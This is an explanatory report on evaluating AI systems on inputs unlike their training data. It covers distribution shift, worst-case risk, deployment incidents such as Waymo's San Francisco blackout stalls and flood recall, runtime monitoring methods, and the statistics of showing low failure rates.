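# Testing deployed AI systems on inputs unlike their training data, including the worst case

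## What it means to test an AI system on inputs unlike its training data

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer collects many inputs, often with the right answer attached to each, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit those answers. Before release, the developer usually scores the model on examples the algorithm did not use. The score predicts later performance fairly well as long as the inputs in use resemble the examples. Often they do not, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a self-driving car encounters snow for the first time. Testing on inputs unlike the training data means finding out how well a system performs in such conditions, on average and at its worst.

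The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists failure on unfamiliar or unusual inputs among the documented reliability problems of general-purpose AI. One of its examples is misclassifying images when the background lighting or context changes. Testing for such failures raises three questions: why the intended use calls for this kind of test when ordinary tests require fewer resources, how closely the test inputs must resemble that use for the results to apply to it, and what limits the collection of further test datasets.

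### Training, test and deployment distributions

A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. A model's training data comes from the training distribution, its evaluation data from the test distribution, and the inputs it receives in use from the deployment distribution. Any difference between the training distribution and either of the others is a distribution shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a shift as a difference between training and test in the joint probability P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct output.

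Covariate shift is a commonly studied special case in which the mix of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a clinic's patients may grow older over the years, while a patient of a given age and symptoms remains as likely to have the disease as before. If a new strain of virus changes what the same symptoms indicate, P(Y | X) has changed, and this is a different kind of shift.

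The usual way to evaluate a model is to shuffle one dataset and withhold a random part of it for testing, so the test and training data have the same distribution. In a dataset of X-rays, for example, the withheld images come from the same machines and the same months as the rest, so a good score on them predicts good performance on more X-rays of that sort. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, point out that any bias in how the data was collected affects both parts. If sunny photographs were easier to find, they will be overrepresented in the test set as well as the training set.

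*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) reports, for several tables of scientific measurements, how many randomly withheld points fell inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that encloses every training point. The share depends on the coordinates. It ranged from 46.0% to 99.6% when the data were reduced to their main directions of variation, but on one dataset it dropped to 1.3% when all 14 features were used. When the researchers instead withheld roughly the top tenth of a single feature, so that the models had to predict beyond their training range, the score the paper uses to compare methods worsened on all eight datasets for every method that uses a single model. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls prediction on inputs similar to the training set interpolation and prediction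 outside it extrapolation, so in its terms a test on randomly withheld points measures mostly interpolation.

### Three senses of "absent from the training data"

An input can lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs to which that distribution gives any probability. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example of a tester who wants to use emergency department records to judge a model for intensive care. Emergency departments don't produce records of patients in their third week on a ventilator, so the tester can't create such a record by reweighting emergency department data.

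Other inputs appear in the training data, but only rarely. Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 chest X-rays in a dataset show patients over 95. A model could misread all 20 and lose only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, but such X-rays would be routine at a nursing home. Yu and colleagues describe this pattern as common for demographic groups, where performance can easily drop when a minority in the training data becomes the majority in the test data.

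An input can also differ from the training data by combining familiar parts in a new way. One example is a version of the river-crossing riddle in which the farmer's boat can hold the wolf, the goat and the cabbage all at once. Its words are common, and so is the puzzle it resembles. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks, traced 8% of current models' wrong answers to errors of this type, in which the model missed the changed detail and solved the well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise.

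The label on a test is a poor guide to the sense in which its inputs are unlike the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which they removed a group of materials from the training data, such as everything containing a given element, and then tested models on that group. On one large database, a neural network explained over 95% of the variation in formation energy for 85% of the withheld elements, and even a simple model made of decision trees did so for 68%. The poor results came mainly from a few nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When Li and colleagues mapped the materials as the models represent them, most of the withheld groups lay in regions that the training data covered well, while the badly predicted ones mostly lay outside. Most of the models describe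 an element by attributes such as its electronegativity, so they represent a withheld element as similar to elements in the training data. A language model that reads chemical symbols as text lacked these attributes and did worst on most of the withheld elements.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce, so the term is meaningful only for a specified training set. The same photograph may be out of distribution for one model but not for its successor, whose larger training set may include similar photographs.

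### Expected loss and worst-case risk

Let f be the model and let the loss ℓ be a number that measures how bad an answer is, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss under a distribution P is the average loss over inputs from P:

R(P) = E_P[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ]

Testers estimate it by averaging the loss over their test cases. Worst-case risk replaces the single distribution P with a set U of possible distributions, the uncertainty set, and takes the highest expected loss that any member of U gives:

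R_worst(U) = sup { R(Q) : Q in U }

The formula does not specify U, and the worst-case risk depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 2% of 900 patients under 80 and on 20% of 100 older patients, for an average error of 3.8%. If U contains every possible distribution over these patients, the worst one puts all its weight on a single misdiagnosed patient, and the worst-case risk is 100%. Any classifier that errs even once has the same worst-case risk, so the figure is useless for choosing between models. If U contains only the two age groups, the worst-case risk is 20%. If U contains every mix in which older patients make up at most half, it is 11%. "Worst case" can therefore refer to a single input, a subpopulation or a whole distribution, and a claim about it is meaningless unless it states which of these is meant and what set it comes from.

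Subbaswamy and colleagues show with real medical data that the choice of what may vary matters. They looked for the conditions under which a diagnostic model does worst. When the whole mix of patients could vary, the worst case had a markedly different age distribution from the original data. The age distribution did not change when only doctors' habits of ordering a test could vary. A hospital that wants to know whether it can safely change its policy on ordering the test needs the second calculation, because the first would mislead it.

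A sensible uncertainty set is based on the operating conditions, meaning the circumstances for which the developer declares the system fit. Engineers of self-driving cars call these the operational design domain. Even with a sensible set, worst-case risk is an average over the worst distribution in the set, so it can hide a disaster that occurs in one case in a million. Tail risk is the probability of severe failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing.

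### Testing, detection and robust training

Much research on unfamiliar inputs has aims other than evaluation. Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs that look unfamiliar while the system is in use, either by comparing each input with the training set or by examining the model's confidence or internal values. Other methods change the model. For example, domain adaptation retrains it for a new kind of input, and distributionally robust optimization trains it to keep its worst-case risk low.

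Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that neither detection nor adaptation tells a certifier how reliable a system is. Knowing that an input is unusual gives little indication of how the model will handle it. Where a safe fallback exists, as in driver assistance, the system can respond to a flagged input by handing control to a human. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it must swerve or hold its course whatever the input. Goldman and Tsotsos add that the detector has its own error rate, which must be measured on the same hard-to-sample inputs. Evaluation can also be useful when retraining is not feasible. Yu and colleagues mention rare diseases, for which there may be too few cases to improve a model but perhaps enough to decide where to trust it.

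### What critical uses demand

Engineers in safety-critical industries work to explicit failure targets. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines four safety integrity levels. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, its limits on failure depend on whether a part runs continuously or only occasionally.

| Safety integrity level | Continuous operation: most failures allowed | Occasional use: most failures allowed |
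|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 uses |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 100 uses |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1,000 uses |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 10,000 uses |

Good image classifiers fall far short of the limits in the continuous-operation column. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an accuracy of about 99% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. An error rate of 1 in 100 per use is on the border between levels 1 and 2. But a camera that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, which at that rate means 360 errors. In the continuous-operation column, level 1 allows one failure in 100,000 hours, or about one error in 3.6 billion images.

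The comparison is harsh on the classifier because the standards concern dangerous failures of a whole function, and most misread images endanger nobody. Some standards also reject the idea that software has a failure probability in the way hardware does. Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts by adding independent backups, keeping a human ready to intervene or restricting where the system operates. These measures would still have to close a 36-million-fold gap.

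A test set of familiar inputs is not enough to show that a system meets these targets, because they apply to the conditions of use. The failure rate in use is the frequency of each kind of situation times the probability of failing in it, summed over all kinds. A system that never errs on familiar inputs, but receives a hazardous unfamiliar one every 1,000 hours and mishandles 1% of those, would fail about once in 100,000 hours. That is the most that level 1 allows, yet the system would have a perfect score on a test set split at random from its training data. Lohn suggests that certifiers grade departures from the training distribution, from "near" to "very far", estimate how often each grade will occur and set a required performance for each. Demonstrating very low failure rates takes far more trials than an ordinary test set contains.

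### Are neural networks brittle?

A brittle component works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. Lohn argued that neural networks do not fit this description, because they fail orders of magnitude too often for critical systems even on familiar inputs, and their performance declines gradually beyond those inputs.

Newer measurements support the claim about familiar inputs, though none of them measures failures per hour of a deployed system. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 recent models 544 short prompts, arranged in families of four near-identical tasks. The five best models still failed on about 2% to 4% of single attempts, and the best model got all 16 attempts right (four on each prompt) in only 92.4% of families. These figures do not estimate errors in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only prompts that at least one of a panel of models had failed. The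 tasks are not trivial for people, since human raters working without tools scored 90.8% on the original prompt of each family. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and customer service tasks. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, while the models' combined score for consistency, robustness and calibrated confidence improved only slightly. Wrong answer keys can also distort all such figures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that they are common enough in popular benchmarks to hide remaining failures. For example, a test set with 1% of its labels wrong cannot confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

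The evidence on gradual decline is more mixed. Lohn altered 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, at ten strengths each, and tested five standard networks on them without retraining. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small covered patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area. Lohn acknowledged that some declines were sudden. For speech, Lohn used published results for the recognition system Deep Speech 2. It got 3.10% of words wrong on clearly read news, against 5.03% for human transcribers. The two were almost level on Indian accents (22.89% and 22.15%), but the system did much worse in real background noise, at 21.59% against 11.84%. Lohn interpreted these results as a decline comparable to that of humans. However, the training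 data may have contained such accents, and Lohn did not compare the networks with humans on the images.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, compared 18 vision networks with humans, using existing human data on 12 families of graded distortion. From the pattern of mistakes, they inferred how abruptly each system passes from precise to coarse recognition. Most families of network were more abrupt than humans, typically by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Vision transformers, a newer design, were indistinguishable from humans, and networks trained on many kinds of noise were smoother. The measure is indirect, and it predicted a sudden collapse of accuracy when the distortion was added noise but the opposite for other manipulations. The networks are also several years old. A small experiment with images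 of digits, in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), fits Lohn's account less well, because predictions were already inaccurate close to the training distribution and got worse with distance.

A smooth curve can also hide abrupt behaviour on single inputs, because it averages over many of them. Among the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, most families of four prompts with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six tries. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped with simulated tool failures but varied widely in how well they handled a rewording of the same request. So Lohn's gradual decline holds for some averages over some distortions, but it doesn't show that a system which handles one input will handle a very similar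 one. How large a change looks to a person is a weak predictor of its effect.

### Secondary datasets

Testing an AI system on inputs unlike its training data requires data from outside the original collection. A secondary dataset is an evaluation dataset gathered separately from the training data and its held-out portion, for example at another hospital. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a site or population that was not used to build it. Separately collected data can still contain familiar content, so testers also have to check the train-test overlap, the extent to which test items or closely related items appear in the training data.

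Subbaswamy and colleagues see two difficulties with this approach. Good results on several datasets support only limited conclusions about the next site if the datasets differ too little or in unknown ways. Collecting data that differ in a planned way would help, but it is often too expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, a lender cannot ethically force its customers to change their spending to see how a loan model responds.

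## What has gone wrong in deployed systems, and what monitoring can measure

After release, a system will encounter some unusual data that its developer could not collect in advance. Its failures can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails. Developers therefore also monitor running systems, often long before anyone knows which outputs were right.

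### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at intersections and in traffic lanes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from three days later, the cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe, and waits for the reply. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

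Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day in most areas.

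City officials say the problems with the cars started earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told a city hall hearing on 2 March 2026 that they began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The hearing record from the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire.

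According to the filing, 829 robotaxis operated in the outage area between noon and 11 PM and made 1,593 stops. The state counts a stop when a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help, and one car can stop several times. SFCTA's record has over 1,500 robotaxis stalling, but that figure counts stops. At most 829 different cars stalled, which is consistent with a Waymo spokesperson's statement to The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 entered the area.

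In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 manual retrievals, and SFCTA's record lists 63. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks and mentions two cars that first responders moved. The totals may differ because the sources count those two cars differently.

The 1,593 long stops include cars stuck in congestion or behind other vehicles, so not all of them happened at dark signals. Dividing them by the 7,000 dark signals crossed therefore gives a rough upper limit of about 23 long stops per 100 crossings.

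### Unfamiliar input or overloaded support?

Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic signals, and the cars crossed thousands of them, so a single dark signal was at most a mildly unfamiliar input. The blackout increased the number of signals that were dark at the same time, which mattered because the cars shared a limited supply of remote workers. KQED put that supply at 70 operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars.

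A little queueing arithmetic shows why such a system can work well for years and then fail within minutes. Let λ be the number of requests per minute, s the minutes an operator needs for each, and c the number of operators. The load is

ρ = λs / c

While ρ stays well below 1, waits are short. Above 1, the queue grows by λ − c/s requests every minute. Suppose 20 operators each need half a minute per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, and after ten minutes 100 cars are standing still. A test of one car at one dark signal would give the same good result in both conditions, because the cars themselves haven't changed.

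Expected loss does not capture this kind of failure because it scores each input separately, while the delay to a Waymo car depended on how many other cars had sent requests. A commentary at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, and that an operator who treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

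This was mainly a failure of remote support under load, but the inputs may also have contributed. The requests surged around sunset, which came shortly before 5 PM in San Francisco that day, and an unlit signal on an unlit street is harder to recognise after dark than at noon. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, but it also writes that the cars recognise inactive signals confidently in "most contexts", which implies that in some contexts they do not.

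Waymo could have exposed the problem in advance only by testing the fleet together with its remote staff. Testers could simulate an evening in which the share of the city's traffic signals that are dark rises in steps from 1% to a third, keep the usual number of operators, and record how long cars wait and how many block a lane. Waymo wrote in its blog post that the confirmation procedure dated from early deployment and had been effective in smaller outages. Each car saw similar conditions in those outages, but the remote staff did not face the load that caused the problem in the blackout.

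Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about non-working signals. A Waymo manager told the hearing that engineers can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need not contact remote staff at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This change reduces the queue by removing a safety check, so it needs its own test. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence about this change, because Waymo's total does not separate crossings that a remote worker confirmed from those that a car made alone.

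### A flooded road and a changed hospital

Four months later a Waymo car failed in a way that a test of a single car could have exposed. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was injured. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

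Lohn argues that detecting an unusual input does not settle how a system will handle it, and this case is an example. Slowing down, a sensible response to a large puddle, was the wrong response here. Either testing before release had not covered deep water on a faster road, or the unsafe response had passed the tests. NHTSA (2026), acknowledging the recall, described the interim remedy as tighter weather limits and updated maps, with the final remedy still in development. Waymo thus narrowed the operating conditions until it could change how the cars behave.

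A recall does not always fix the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another defect, which Waymo reported in June 2026. Its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In November California ordered the cars off its freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). At the end of that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the reasons as entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. An incident gives testers a valuable new case, but construction zones vary widely, and a fix for one layout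 may not work on the next.

A medical model can become unreliable when its patients change, even if its software stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, to issue alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Covid-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so P(Y | X) changed as well as the mix of patients. External validation at other hospitals in 2019 could not have revealed this problem, because no hospital had such patients yet.

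The staff at Michigan could notice the failure more easily because the model produced too many alerts. If the same shift had made it miss cases of sepsis, they would have seen fewer alerts and might have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

### Why incident reports do not give failure rates

The expected number of reports is roughly the product of three quantities:

reports ≈ N × p × r

Here N is the number of times the system met the condition, p is the probability that it failed, and r is the probability that someone reported the failure. Ten reports could come from 20 encounters with a failure rate of 50% and full reporting, or from 100,000 encounters with a failure rate of 1% and one failure in 100 reported. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether a system fails often or rarely in that condition.

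N, the denominator, is often secret or unrecorded. Waymo at first said the number of its blackout stops was confidential. It later released that number but kept the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Calculating a rate for the flood failure would require knowing how many deep floods Waymo's cars had met and avoided. Even an accurate denominator may not be the relevant one. Waymo told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That can be true even if the fleet performs badly in blackouts, because blackouts make up a tiny share of the driving.

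The reporting probability r depends on how visible the failure is. When an empty car blocks a fire engine, bystanders film it and officials soon hear about it. An applicant whom a loan model wrongly rejects may never learn of the error. A collection of incidents will therefore overrepresent public, physical and dramatic failures. Reports also arrive after the harm. Waymo responded quickly, imposing new restrictions on the day of the flood, but only after the car had entered the water.

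### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Monitoring avoids the selection problem because it covers every input, but the right answers, or labels, come late or never. A bank may learn only after months whether a borrower defaults. The simplest monitors, including Waymo's new alert, count things that need no labels, such as alerts per patient or requests to remote staff. A jump in the count shows that something has changed, but not whether the model has become worse or by how much.

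In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate how a shift in the data affects a model's performance by recreating the shift on older data whose labels are already known. The main difficulty is that different causes can produce the same shift. Their running example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, and more of them will leave. Or a failed database operation may have filled the activity fields with zeros, so that the model's input data is wrong but customers are as loyal as before.

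Existing methods for estimating a model's performance assume one of two causes for a change in its data. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to old records that resemble current ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed, so it matches current records to old ones and reuses the old labels. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1.

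| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A method that assumes the wrong cause can do worse than no method. In the second row, importance weighting gives extra weight to earlier customers with zero activity. Those customers had stopped listening and were likely to cancel, unlike the current customers whose activity data was missing.

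The new method treats the two causes separately. Engineers first use the records that data systems keep about themselves, such as a flag for each failed database join, to find out which faults are present and how common they are. They then inflict the same faults at the same rate on the old labelled records. Next they reweight those records to match the current population, using only variables A that the faults have left comparable. Each record gets the weight

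w(A) = P_now(A) / P_old(A)

Finally, they run the model on the altered records and score it against the known labels. They can rerun the test with one fault repaired to estimate how much that repair would help.

Leest and colleagues tried this on twelve public datasets with differing populations and on three that extend over time, covering cancellations, taxi trips and loan defaults. The population changes were real, but the researchers injected the faults. On the cancellation dataset with missing data, assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Importance weighting reduced this to 4.9 and the combined method to 3.0. The combined method was usually the most accurate. There were exceptions, such as the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, where reusing the old score was more accurate. Reweighting to the current population improved the estimates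 of how much repairs would help in every combination of dataset, fault type and metric.

These tests favoured the method because the researchers specified which faults they had injected. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, specifying only one was enough for the method to beat importance weighting on every dataset and metric, and its error fell as the researchers specified more. They did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault.

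A simulated twelve-week deployment, in which labels arrived 37 days late, shows a strength and a weakness of the method. In week 6 the most conspicuous fault was a failed join that affected a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a changed payment mapping would have gained the most. In week 8 performance deteriorated sharply and the method missed it. The deterioration occurred even without the injected faults, and it coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate from the week before. Leest and colleagues could not establish why.

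That miss is consistent with the assumptions behind the weights, which are that the old data contain every value of A that now occurs, and that records with the same A have the same mix of other features and outcomes as before. The sepsis alert would have violated the second assumption. Giving more weight to the records of feverish patients from 2019 increases their share of the data, but those patients still have the illnesses of 2019.

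### Combining shift detectors with known accuracies

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, take a different route, in which the detectors that earlier served only as warning lights become measuring instruments. They borrow the event tree from nuclear and aerospace engineering, a diagram that splits possible events into branches and assigns a probability to each. The first branch here is whether an input is familiar or shifted, and the next is whether the model gets it right:

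accuracy = (1 − p) × a_familiar + p × a_shifted

The two accuracies, a_familiar and a_shifted, come from labelled data collected before deployment. The share of shifted inputs, p, comes from a detector that runs alongside the model. Since detectors make mistakes, the raw share of flagged inputs, t, needs a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (t − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

TPR is the share of shifted inputs that the detector flags, and TNR is the share of familiar inputs that it does not flag. If both are 90% and the detector flags 26% of recent images, the estimated share of shifted images is p = (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%. On NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by context, the researchers' classifier was right on 94% of familiar test images and about 25% of images from other contexts. If a fifth of the images were shifted, its accuracy would be about 80%, but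 a test on familiar images would still give 94%.

The correction works badly with weak detectors, because its denominator approaches zero and magnifies every error in t. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tried six detectors on each dataset and used the best. On NICO++ the best had a balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) of 0.90, which multiplies errors by 1.25. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the best reached only 0.61, which multiplies them by about 4.5. Counting flags over a longer window reduces random error but makes the system slower to respond when conditions change.

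The researchers simulated deployment on five image datasets by mixing familiar and shifted images at set rates. Errors in the estimated accuracy were typically between 1 and 10 percentage points. When shifts were common, the method's estimates were more accurate than the ordinary test score, often by a factor of ten or more. When shifts were rare, the method generally offered no improvement because the ordinary score was already about right. The simulation helped the method by making each batch of images entirely familiar or entirely shifted. With mixed batches, the errors were much larger, and checking images one at a time worked better.

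In a medical example, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assigned illustrative costs to the branches for a model that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Once about 40% of the images were shifted, using the model alone cost more than having a clinician review every case. When the detector referred suspicious images to a clinician, the cost did not exceed that of full clinician review until about 90% of the images were shifted. The method substantially underestimated the cost of using the model alone when most images were shifted.

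The polyp data also show the method's most doubtful assumption, that one number can describe accuracy on all shifted inputs. The model succeeded on 87% of familiar test images, but on 74%, 71% and 33% of the images in three outside collections. Someone who calibrated the method on the 71% collection and then deployed the model where its accuracy on shifted images was 33% would overestimate its overall accuracy by 19 points if half the images were shifted, even with a perfect detector. The detector's hit rate can also change between kinds of shift.

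Like the method of Leest and colleagues, this one needs labelled examples that behave like the new inputs. These are hardest to get for conditions that nobody foresaw. Its errors are typically a percentage point or more, which may be good enough to decide when to retrain a photo classifier, but it cannot confirm the low failure rates that the stricter safety integrity levels require.

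## How many tests a safety claim needs, and what a biased sample can show

Strict safety targets allow so few failures that a tester may never observe one. A record without failures is still evidence, and a short formula shows how strong that evidence is. The formula holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the intended use, but most test data come from wherever they were easy to collect.

### The rule of three

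Suppose a system fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest failure rate that remains plausible, testers set the probability of a clean record to 5% and solve for p:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

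Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 300 operations without a death, the upper 95% limit on the death rate is 1%. This means that if the rate were above 1%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no deaths in 300 operations. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

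Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours, which matches the strictest safety integrity level for continuous operation. Demonstrating that a vehicle meets this limit takes 300 million hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That would take one car about 34,000 years of driving day and night, or a thousand cars about 34 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 474 million hours.

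The test is also hard to pass. A system that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of running 300 million hours without a failure, while a system ten times better has a 74% chance. The limits for occasional use are much easier to test, since showing a rate of at most one failure in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

Some statisticians consider the rule too cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test record with existing knowledge, and warns that deliberately conservative bounds can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a machine fails if any of its ten parts fails, and each part has passed 1,000 tests. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on each part's failure rate, and adding the ten limits gives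 3% for the machine. But applying the same derivation to the sum of the ten failure rates gives a limit of 0.3% for the whole machine.

Existing knowledge can therefore reduce the number of tests needed, sometimes by a lot. Relying on it is hardest to justify for conditions in which earlier systems never operated.

### Miles needed and miles driven

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. It used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark and calculated the mileage needed to support three claims, each at 95% confidence. For the last claim in the table, it also required an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real.

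| Claim about the cars | Miles needed, for deaths | Miles needed, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

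Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven about as far as the smallest of the figures for deaths, 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) gave a total of more than 220 million through the end of March. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

That does not yet demonstrate a death rate at or below the human one, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's main tables combine deaths with serious injuries. They show about 3 crashes that caused a death or serious injury, 95% fewer than the human benchmark of about 58, but not whether any were fatal. If one of them killed someone, the required mileage rises to about 435 million, and if two did, to about 578 million.

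The required mileage also depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles without a death. Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets the target at half the human rate, applies a safety factor of 2 and gets about 844 million miles without a failure.

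RAND's claim about testing before release still holds, because Waymo drove most of these miles while carrying passengers. One of RAND's largest figures, 11 billion miles, would take 55 years at the current pace of 200 million miles a year. However, that figure is for detecting an improvement of only 20%, and larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. By RAND's formula, showing that a fleet has halved the death rate takes about 1.1 billion miles, or five to six years at the same pace.

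The evidence is already strong for more common outcomes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans. Chance cannot plausibly explain these gaps. But a low rate of ordinary crashes does not prove a low rate of deaths, because the two can have different causes.

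### Why the tests must be random draws from use

The derivation of the rule gives every test the same failure probability. That probability belongs to the test distribution, so the rule limits the failure rate in use only if the tests are random draws from the deployment distribution. Let w be the share of use that takes place in conditions the tests never include. The system might fail every time in those conditions, so all that a clean record establishes is that the failure rate in use is at most about

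(1 − w) × 3/n + w

More tests shrink only the first term and leave w, the share of operating hours outside the tested conditions, unchanged. If w is one in a million, no number of failure-free tests can show a failure rate below one in a million. To support a target of one failure in 100 million hours, the tester must reduce w below one in 100 million or find other evidence of how the system behaves in the untested conditions.

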